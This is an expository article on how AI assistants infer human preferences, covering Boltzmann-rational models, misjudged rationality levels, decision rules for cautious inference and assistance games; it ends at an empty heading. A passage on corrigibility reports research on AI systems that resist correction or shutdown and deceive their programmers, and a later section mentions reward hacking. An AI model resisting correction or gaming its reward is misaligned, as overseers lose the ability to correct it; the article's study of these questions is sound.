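# Overestimating or underestimating the human: which error is safer for an AI assistant

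## How an assistant infers what a person wants

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do. People often find it hard to write down their wishes in full and easier to demonstrate a task, correct a mistake or pick the better of two results, so designers of robots, route planners and language models let their systems learn from such behaviour. These systems rely on a human model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what they want. Real people never fit the model exactly. An assistant may assume they have more skill, knowledge or consistency than they do, or less, and either error causes problems.

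Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person who wants an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The person teaches the arm by steering it through the motion with a joystick, which means coordinating many joints at once. In the best demonstration this person can give, the cup tilts and some of the coffee spills. When the arm later carries a cup on its own, it could either keep the cup level or reproduce the tilt. The recorded motion is consistent with either goal, because a practised user who wanted to pour out a little coffee might have steered the arm along the same path.

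### From behaviour to reward

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. For the coffee task, one candidate function gives more points the less coffee spills, and a rival gives more points the more coffee spills. The robot cannot observe which of the two describes the person, so it gives each a prior probability, say one half, and updates these by Bayes' rule after every demonstration. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have given that demonstration, then rescales the results to sum to one. That chance comes from the human model, so the same demonstration can support a different reward function if the human model changes.

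Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants, expressed as a reward function, from their behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Economists estimate consumers' preferences from their choices in much the same way. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and name Google Maps as the largest published real-world use they know of. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

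### The Boltzmann formula

The usual human model is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational: the person tends to choose better options but sometimes slips, and costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the person picks c with a probability proportional to exp(β r(c)). Written out in full:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

The sum runs over the choice set, the options the person could in fact have chosen. β is the rationality level. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option.

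Suppose someone chooses between a steady route for the cup, worth 1 point, and a jerky route, worth 0. The chance that they choose the steady route is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). In the last column below, the gap between the routes is 3 points instead of 1.

| β | Picks the better route (gap of 1 point) | Picks the worse route (gap of 1 point) | Picks the worse route (gap of 3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
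| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 18% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.00003% |

The same figures determine how much an observer learns from a choice. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a person values the steady route at 1 and the jerky one at 0, or the reverse. If the robot's human model has β = 0.5, seeing the person take the steady route once raises its probability that they prefer that route from 50 to 62 per cent. With β = 5, the probability rises to 99.3 per cent. Ten such choices in a row at β = 0.5 provide exactly as much evidence as one at β = 5.

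Only the product of β and r enters the formula. A person with β = 1 and rewards ten times as large would choose just like a person with β = 10, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Other researchers use a temperature, 1/β, which rises as choices get noisier; a temperature of 0.2 is a β of 5.

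Economists derive the same formula, which they call multinomial logit, from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, they suppose that the person always chooses the best option, given circumstances that the observer cannot see. A low β then measures the observer's ignorance rather than the person's carelessness. The choices look identical either way, but the difference matters to an assistant because an unexpected choice may be a slip that deserves correction, or it may reflect something the person knows and the assistant does not.

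Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off can, like demonstrations, count as choices from a set of alternatives, often an implicit one. The set for a comparison has two members, while Ghosal and colleagues take the set for an emergency stop to be all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot. Developers of language models rely on comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters pick the better of two answers and a reward model learns from their picks. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with the answers that the rater compares.

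### Assistance games and corrigibility

In plain reward inference, an assistant learns what a person wants by watching them act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from someone's morning coffee would want coffee itself, when it should fetch coffee for the person. Second, a person who knows the robot is learning has reason to teach it, by explaining the steps or showing where the spare supplies are, which an efficient worker acting alone would never do. The paper instead proposes the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which person and assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant therefore gains from observing and asking. For years researchers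 could solve only very simple versions of the game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures they had in mind. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's own actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the finished share of the house from 71 to 80 per cent. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, which in the long run secure at least about 63 per cent of the best reward the pair could jointly earn. The assistant still needs a model of human behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with a poor one could perform badly with real people.

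Accepting correction is a separate requirement from learning well. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds successors. They argue that this is difficult because an agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by staying switched on and keeping the goal, so it resists correction by default. Uncertainty about the goal is not enough to prevent this. A system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure only whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, would still resist programmers who tried to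 stop it from drugging people. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such resistance is as widespread as many writers suppose, since an agent may also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respect for human preferences. Deference is narrower than corrigibility and means that the assistant lets the person's choice stand in a single decision, including a choice to stop the assistant, which the off-switch game models mathematically.

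### What an assistant can misjudge

A mismatch between the human model and the way the person behaves is a misspecification. It can concern quite separate features of the person:

- Noise: the user's thumb slips on the joystick, and the cup tilts by accident.
- Bias: a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use the case to show how a systematic misjudgement of time can pass for a wish to finish late.
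- Ability: the user wants the cup level but cannot coordinate the joints well enough to keep it so.
- Knowledge: someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew this will infer a taste for walks, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on the pitfalls of reward inference.
- Intention to teach: a person who could as well use the pavement crosses the grass to show a robot that grass is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call this person pedagogic, and call a person who simply pursues the goal literal.

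Several of these can contribute to one action. The user who spills may have slipped, may be unable to do better, or may not have noticed how full the cup was.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an assistant cannot learn the human model and the reward function together without further assumptions, however much data it has. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would still fit, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function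 is.

Some of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are absurd. The coffee user might want nothing and move the joystick out of fixed habit. The user might steer flawlessly and want exactly those movements, each for its own sake, or might hate all of them and always pick the one they hate most. Reversing both the true reward function and the planner also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

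Preferring the simplest explanation does not distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and in any reasonable programming language the mirror image is about as short as the truth. The absurd pairs are probably even shorter than a sensible one, though this is a conjecture and the point about the mirror image does not depend on it. Applying p to R yields the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour, and the absurd pairs add only a few lines to such a description. A sensible pair also has to record how strong each bias is in each setting. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine, and a full account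 of the person would have to include that difference.

In one poker example, Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, and there are two plausible explanations. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning hand. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact negatives of each other.

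Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found the same problem in a much narrower setting. Their user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but misperceives results at a fixed rate. If the user mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes, options that succeed 50 and 20 per cent of the time will seem to succeed 70 and 52 per cent of the time. The user will then behave exactly like a clear-sighted user whose options really have those higher rates, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell which user it is. Intervention sometimes helps. If the observer makes one option fail many times in a row, a clear-sighted user abandons it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news more heavily the surer they already are, keeps choosing it. However, this test can fail to detect misperception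 at a fixed rate, and it works only because Biechy and colleagues specify in advance how both users learn and choose.

People often agree about what another person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An assistant needs such assumptions too. Shah and colleagues consider assuming either that the person is close to optimal, or that the assistant already knows what the person wants in some tasks and can measure the person's weaknesses there. The first assumption rules out the user who detests every movement. It does little to explain the spilled coffee, since a skilled user who wants a slight tilt and a somewhat clumsy user who wants none may both be close to optimal. The second helps only if the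 person plans the same way in other tasks, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

So an assistant has to rely on a model of the person that its data cannot fully check, and its designers have to choose which way that model should err. While the assistant is learning, the model determines how much a demonstration, comparison or correction reveals about the reward function. When the person gives an order or reaches for the off switch, the model determines how far the assistant should trust the person's judgement over its own. Is it safer in each case to overestimate the person or to underestimate them, and does the answer depend on whether the assistant has misjudged the person's noise, biases, abilities, knowledge or intention to teach?

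## Three rules for choosing the safer error

An assistant that overestimates a person trusts evidence it should have discounted, and an assistant that underestimates the person discounts evidence it should have trusted. To call one of these errors safer, a designer needs a rule for comparing their consequences. Researchers who study assistants mostly draw on three such rules from decision theory:

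- Expected loss: multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. The safer choice has the smaller total.
- Maximin: ignore the probabilities and find the worst payoff each choice can bring. The safer choice has the better worst payoff.
- Minimax regret: for each way the person might be, work out how far a choice falls short of the best choice for such a person. The safer choice has the smaller maximum shortfall.

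### Unequal costs

Suppose an assistant must settle on a single estimate m of a person's skill θ. Each unit of overestimation costs a, and each unit of underestimation costs b. The expected loss is

L(m) = a · E[max(m − θ, 0)] + b · E[max(θ − m, 0)]

Raising m slightly increases the loss at rate a if θ is below m and reduces it at rate b if θ is above m. If F(m) is the probability that the skill is m or less, the expected loss is smallest where these two effects cancel, a · F(m) = b · (1 − F(m)), so F(m) = b/(a + b). The best estimate is therefore the b/(a + b) quantile of the assistant's belief, which is the median when a and b are equal. If the loss is 4 per unit of overestimation and 1 per unit of underestimation, the best estimate is the 20th percentile, a level of skill that the person has an 80 per cent chance of exceeding.

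Suppose an assistant believes a person's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and each point of overestimation adds 4 to the loss while each point of underestimation adds 1. The best estimate is then 2, with an expected loss of 4, compared with 6.25 for the median estimate of 5. An estimate of 0 has an expected loss of 5, so a designer can also underestimate too much. The downward adjustment from the median shrinks as the assistant learns more. If it knows that the skill lies between 4 and 6, the best estimate is 4.4, close to the middle.

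The two worst-case rules also pick 2 when the assistant knows only that the skill lies between 0 and 10, because the largest possible overestimate and the largest possible underestimate then both give a loss of 8. They would still pick 2 if the assistant became almost certain that the skill was above 8, whereas the expected-loss estimate would rise above 8. The quantile formula assumes that each extra unit of error in a given direction adds the same loss, so it would not hold exactly for a robot arm that spills nothing until the cup passes a certain angle.

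### Trusting or discounting a choice

Often the assistant has only two options. When a person picks one of two routes for the robot arm, the assistant can treat the choice as a sign of what they want, or discount it and keep its prior belief. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| | Person is reliable | Person is unreliable | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the choice | 10 | −8 | −8 | 10 |
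| Discount it | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the person is reliable, trusting has an expected value of 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8. Discounting has an expected value of 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2. Trusting is better when 14p > 10, which means p must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Maximin favours discounting because its worst outcome is 2, compared with −8 for trusting. Minimax regret also favours discounting, because trusting an unreliable person scores 10 points less than the best available choice, while discounting a reliable person scores only 4 less.

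The threshold of 5/7 follows from the earlier quantile result. Overestimating the person carries a loss of 10 and underestimating them a loss of 4, so the assistant should act on the 2/7 quantile of its belief. That quantile is "reliable" only if the chance that the person is unreliable is below 2/7, which means the chance that they are reliable is above 5/7.

Neither worst-case rule uses p. At p = 0.99, trusting averages 9.82 points and discounting 5.96, yet both rules still select discounting, which gives up almost 4 points on average to guard against a one-in-a-hundred event. That is a large loss if the 99 per cent is sound, but it may be worth accepting if the figure is little better than a guess.

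If the assistant may randomise, the minimax regret choice is less extreme. Trusting with probability 2/7 would reduce the largest expected regret from 4 to about 2.9. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same kind of mixture for deciding who should receive a treatment when the data cannot show whether it helps or harms.

### The Bayesian objection

Ideally, as a Bayesian may point out, the assistant need not err in either direction. It can keep a probability for every human model, average each action's payoff over all of them and take the action with the best average. At p = 0.8, such an assistant trusts the choice without assuming that the person is reliable. The 20th percentile is the best estimate only for an assistant that must act on a single number.

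Real assistants fall short of the ideal, first because they cannot do all the calculations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that an engineer writes for a robot as evidence of what she wants. An exact calculation would compare it with every other reward function she could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem, so the paper uses approximations. A designer who shortens an assistant's list of human models to reduce computation has to decide which to drop. If only high values of β remain, the assistant cannot represent an erratic person.

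The prior may also be wrong. If an assistant puts the chance of reliability at 80 per cent when only 60 per cent of its users are reliable, it will trust their choices and average 2.8 points instead of 4.4. Watching them for longer may not correct the prior, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. One remedy is to replace the single probability with a range. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) calls this an imprecise belief, a set of probability distributions, and scores each action by the distribution under which it does worst. The assistant in this example would then trust the choice only if the lowest probability in its range exceeded 5/7.

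The most serious difficulty is that the right human model may not be on the list. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who knows a person's complete policy, meaning the probability of every action in every situation. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, which measures how much less the person values later rewards, then for some reward functions the observer will infer something very different from the truth. A slight error about how actions change the world has the same effect. An error in β alone is harmless in this setting because it leaves the inferred ranking of policies intact. So an assistant that averaged carefully over β could still badly misjudge what the person wants if it had the discount rate slightly wrong.

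Worst-case rules also have this difficulty, because planning for the worst case on a list protects nobody if the list omits the truth. The designer can't solve this by including every possibility. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example with three actions in which rewards may be arbitrarily large or small. Every policy then has an infinitely bad worst case, so maximin ranks them all equally.

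### Caution needs a fallback

Discounting the person's choice has a payoff of 6 or 2 only because the assistant has a tolerable plan of its own as a fallback. If the fallback were to do nothing, with a payoff of 0 either way, trusting the person would have the higher expected payoff when p exceeded 4/9. Minimax regret would also favour trust, but maximin would not. With the original fallback, if the assistant could find out whether the person was reliable by asking a question that reduced its payoff by 1 point, asking would have a higher expected payoff than either trusting or discounting for any p between 25 and 90 per cent. And if the assistant's default is to obey, the fallback is to trust the person's choice. "Conservative" therefore has no definite meaning until the designer specifies what the assistant does when it sets the evidence aside.

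Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated world called Lavaland. An engineer writes a reward function that sends a robot to a target and prefers dirt to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training map contains none. The robot would have behaved identically in training whatever value she had given lava, so its inference leaves that value uncertain. It then picks the path with the best worst-case reward over a sample of the reward functions she might have meant.

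This worst-case comparison is meaningless without a reference point. Suppose route A beats route B by 3 points under one candidate reward function and loses by 1 under another. If the designer fixes B's score at zero, A scores 3 or −1, so its worst case is below zero and the robot takes B. If she fixes A's score at zero, B scores −3 or 1, so the robot takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. A robot that compares each path with the starting position tends to stay put when it is unsure. A robot that compares each path with behaviour in training reproduces what it would have done there. This worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training map.

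The cautious robot avoided lava that a literal-minded robot drove into. It did so even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square, though it did worse when the engineer's reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. However, the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid a pot of gold. Its caution also depends on how good it thinks the engineer is at writing reward functions. In one version of the method, β acts as the number of demonstrations the robot imagines she has given, so a robot that overestimates her skill becomes too sure of what she meant.

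Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give their agent an explicit fallback, a reference policy that represents some existing way of behaving. The agent also has a proxy reward, whose correlation with the true reward under that policy is r, and it maximises its payoff under the worst reward function with that correlation. It is then guaranteed to improve on the reference policy by at least r times the proxy reward it earns, minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the reference. When r is 1, the penalty vanishes and the agent follows the proxy, but when r is low, it has little to gain by leaving the reference policy. Across five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalised departures while trusting a single proxy. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the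 reference policy sometimes produces, and it requires the designer to judge r correctly.

### Asking until the regret is small

When the assistant's fallback is to ask, it can also use minimax regret to choose what to ask about. The program in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) starts with upper and lower bounds on each unknown reward. It finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret, then asks whether a particular reward exceeds the midpoint of its range. It chooses rewards that are still uncertain and that matter either to its own plan or to the rival plan that could outperform it by the most. Regan and Boutilier credit the minimax regret rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

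In small random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the program found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. Most of the uncertainty remained, with the ranges still at 68 per cent of their original total width. Always halving the widest range reduced this to 16 per cent but lowered regret more slowly, because many of the questions concerned rewards that made no difference. In a second test, the program allocated computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the combinations. Questions guided by maximin covered 68 per cent and produced worse plans.

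Minimax regret is much harder to compute than maximin. Finding the exact minimax-regret plan was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation kept the average error well below 10 per cent. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a plan's total reward is linear in the unknown rewards, which greatly simplifies the search for the maximin plan, the one with the best worst case. Regan and Boutilier also assume that every answer is correct. A single mistaken answer could permanently exclude the true reward, so a program that is cautious about rewards still overestimates the person who answers its questions.

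Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy of a simple, fixed kind is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They then let the designer prepare several policies and choose among them once the true situation becomes clear. Adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to near zero. An assistant that could learn how reliable a person is just before acting might likewise do well with two plans, one for trusting the person's judgment and one for discounting it, but Lutz and colleagues assume that this knowledge arrives in time and takes no effort to obtain. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recommends a set of actions at each step instead of one. Any sequence of choices from these sets keeps the loss within a fixed limit, whichever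 candidate model is true.

All these regrets compare the assistant with the best plan it could have followed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose a more demanding benchmark for assistance games, called assistance regret. It is the gap between what the person and the assistant earned together and what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Suppose a person wants tea on 50 days and coffee on another 50, but always presses the left of two buttons. An assistant that always brings tea is right on 50 days and could not have done better given those presses. Its assistance regret is still 50 cups, because the pair could have used the left button for tea and the right for coffee.

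The benchmark counts a failure to communicate as a loss, whoever is at fault. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can improve on the 63 per cent guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved. The person and the assistant reach that level faster if they agree on a code beforehand. But the guarantee requires both of them to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which may be too much to ask of an ordinary user.

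### Between the average and the worst case

Maximin can lead to absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with the bad outcomes. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions and chooses the policy that maximises

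λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (average return in the worst cases)

The worst cases are a fixed share of the distribution, such as the worst 5 per cent, and their average is called conditional value at risk. At λ = 1 the rule is ordinary expected value, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, the worst 5 per cent of cases all involve an unreliable person, so the assistant would trust the choice only if λ were above about 0.89.

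In one test, the method scheduled repairs for an ageing machine when the cost of neglect was probably low but might be very high. The policy with the best average return never repaired the machine. The policy optimised only for the worst 1 per cent of cases sometimes repaired it midway through its life and always did so at the last stage. Policies optimised for a mix of the two had slightly lower average returns but did much better in the worst cases.

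Another test used one demonstration, in which a person walked to an exit across white squares and avoided red ones. The robot then started from a corner where the shortest way out crossed red. When it maximised its return in the worst 5 per cent of cases, it took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. When it maximised its advantage over the demonstrator in the worst 5 per cent of cases, it avoided red. Both runs used the same evidence and the same degree of caution, and differed only in whether the robot's return was compared with the demonstrator's.

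Brown and colleagues set β to 10, which allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and the first of these cautious policies departed from the demonstration on one square. With a much larger β, it copied every move. Caution about the reward function therefore did not make up for overestimating the demonstrator, because a robot that treats every step as deliberate is less uncertain about the reward, so its caution has less effect.

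On small simulated problems, BROIL beat both a pure worst-case method and one that ignored risk, but Brown and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous movement and to environments whose workings are unknown. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure at each step to the agent's uncertainty about rewards or about the effects of its actions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) favours actions whose estimated reward is high relative to its variance. This made returns more consistent, especially where the estimates were very uncertain, but a policy that ignores the variance can get higher returns when the estimates are accurate.

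### Lowering β after a surprise

An assistant can also revise its estimate of the person as they interact. If β is fitted in advance from calibration data and then held fixed, it cannot adjust when a predictable person suddenly changes course. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. In the paper's example, a small drone predicts that a walker will head straight for a known goal. If the walker swerves, the drone lowers β, its predictions spread over more of the room and it keeps further away. The walker may be rational and avoiding a coffee spill that the drone cannot detect.

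Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to β = 0.5 and β = 5, and the walker takes a step that is 1 point worse than the alternative. The chance of such a step is 38 per cent at β = 0.5 and 0.7 per cent at β = 5, so the probability of the lower value jumps to 98 per cent. The drone's confidence recovers much more slowly, because a good step is only 1.6 times as likely at β = 5 as at β = 0.5, and it takes nine in a row to bring the odds back to even. Fisac and colleagues also give old observations less weight over time, so that a past swerve does not count for ever.

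They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. One version of the drone updated β, while two others kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When the walkers behaved as the model expected, all three did about equally well. When a walker avoided the unseen spill, the updating drone generally kept a greater distance than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When a walker headed for a goal unknown to the drone, all three kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster. So fixing β at 0.05, which assumes an almost random walker, did not make the drone safer. However, the recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the drone tends to underestimate the collision risk along a path.

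The original calculations were slow, which limited how fast robots could move and how many people they could track. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. They predicted one person's movements about 125 times a second, up to 300 times faster than a simple version on an ordinary processor, and steered a real robot among as many as five people.

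At first the robot was too cautious around people, because the places where they might go filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore had it assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. Trusting people more in this way gave the robot more room to move, but it also removed some protection against a sudden start. The robot still had near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

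## How much noise to assume in a person's choices

Designers often leave the rationality level β at 1 without asking whether that suits the person or the task. Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when β is wrong, and they advise designers to measure it if possible and otherwise to underestimate it.

### The argument for a low β

Suppose an assistant is considering two reward functions for the coffee cup and finds them equally likely. Under one, the steady route is worth 1 point more than the jerky route, and under the other it is worth 1 point less. The person wants the steady route but slips and steers along the jerky one. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in the true reward function drops from 50 per cent to

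1 / (1 + exp(β))

which is 38 per cent at an assumed β of 0.5, 27 per cent at 1 and 0.7 per cent at 5. One correct choice later on would bring the belief back to 50 per cent in all three cases. Until then, the assistant that assumed 0.5 has only a mild leaning towards the wrong goal, while the one that assumed 5 is almost certain of it.

Ghosal and colleagues generalise this with three propositions:

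- If the person never makes a mistake, no reward function fits their choices better than the true one, whatever β the assistant assumes.
- The assistant becomes more confident in its conclusions as the assumed β rises.
- If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

If all three hold, a low β protects the assistant against an erratic person and does no harm with a perfect one.

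### Gaps in the proofs

The claim about the perfect person is false as stated. The proof leaves out the Boltzmann formula's sum over all the options, which also depends on the reward function. Suppose the true reward function puts the better of two options 0.1 points ahead, and a rival reward function puts it 10 points ahead. With an assumed β of 1, the true function gives the better option a probability of 52 per cent, and the rival gives it more than 99.99 per cent. A perfect person picks the better option, and that choice favours the rival by almost two to one. Both functions rank the options in the same order, so the mistake does no harm in this choice, but an assistant that believed in the 10-point gap would give up far too much elsewhere to secure the better option.

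The claim holds when β is 0, because every reward function then fits equally well. It also holds in the limit as β goes to infinity, when every reward function that ranks the chosen option first fits perfectly. It can fail at values in between, including the low positive values a cautious designer would pick.

The argument about confidence also covers only the two extremes. At β = 0 the assistant learns nothing from the person's choice, and as β goes to infinity it rules out every reward function under which that choice was not the best available. Between the extremes, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely at first, and the chosen option is better than the alternative by 1 point under the first and by 0.1 points under the second. The assistant then gives the first a probability of 50 per cent at β = 0, 61 per cent at β = 5 and 50 per cent again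 in the limit.

The proof shows that if the chosen option is worth g points less than the best one, its probability is at most exp(−βg). This upper bound shrinks exponentially as β increases, but the probability may rise before it falls. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 points, and a person picks the one worth 0.9. Under the true reward function, the probability of that choice is 33 per cent at β = 0, 42 per cent at β = 2 and 12 per cent at β = 20. A near miss is therefore more likely from a moderately competent person than from someone choosing at random.

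A narrower argument still holds. When the candidate reward functions disagree about which option is best, as they do for the coffee cup, a slip makes an assistant that assumes a high β nearly certain of the wrong goal. The propositions do not show that a low β has no drawbacks, so that part of the case relies on experiments.

### Simulated and real users

Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their tests on a ten-by-ten grid of squares in four colours. Each colour carried a reward, and the robot had to infer the four rewards from five demonstrations, five comparisons or five emergency stops. It then planned a route using its average estimate of the rewards. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot did as well as one that knew the true rewards and 1 means it did no better than moving at random. One version of the robot assumed a β of 1, another was given the simulated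 person's true β, and a third fitted β to earlier feedback in which the person pursued rewards the robot already knew.

When the simulated people were much noisier than the default robot assumed, it had far higher regret than the other two robots, which performed almost identically. When the people were more reliable than it assumed, all three robots had similar regret. The default robot's estimates of the colour values were less accurate in those cases, but the errors made little difference to its routes.

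The set-up helps to explain why underestimating the human did so little harm. The candidate reward functions pointed in every direction and were treated as equally likely beforehand, so the robot had no initial preference for any route, and weak evidence was enough to turn it the right way. Underestimating would have done more harm if the robot had started with a firm but mistaken belief.

The advice also worked for some simulated demonstrators who did not fit the Boltzmann formula. A fitted β reduced regret when they were short-sighted about later rewards or paid attention only to the most intense moments of a route. When they had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a robot that knew the biases exactly. Lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 narrowed the gap for short-sighted demonstrators, and raising it to 5 widened it. Fitting β did not help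 with demonstrators who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about what would happen next.

Seven people then tried the grid. They had unlimited time for the comparisons, but the demonstrations ran at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they didn't press a key. Each person had five reward functions, and the robot inferred each one using a β fitted to that person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved on the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to perfect. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The sample is small, and the study compared a fitted β with the default, so it is stronger evidence for measuring β than for guessing low.

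### Choosing what to ask

A robot that chooses its own questions uses β twice, first to predict which question will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best question depends on β even when the person is equally reliable at everything. Demonstrations are more informative from a reliable person, because that person has picked one route out of many. An erratic person is likely to produce one of the many routes that reveal little. A comparison avoids this problem by offering only two routes, and the robot can choose two that would distinguish between the reward functions it is considering.

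In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. The default robot therefore underestimated how reliable the person's comparisons were and overestimated how reliable their demonstrations were. Using the correct β values to choose questions helped a great deal, because the robot then asked for comparisons. In another simulation, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations with either the default or the correct values, so correcting β mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

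Assuming a low β for everyone would not have solved the problem of selecting which type of feedback to request, because it makes comparisons look best even for people who could have given an excellent demonstration. Jeon and colleagues found in their tests that a robot does best to start with demonstrations and then refine its estimate with comparisons, but they treated every answer as free of error. If the demonstrator is erratic, starting with demonstrations wastes the early questions.

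### When a wrong β changes nothing

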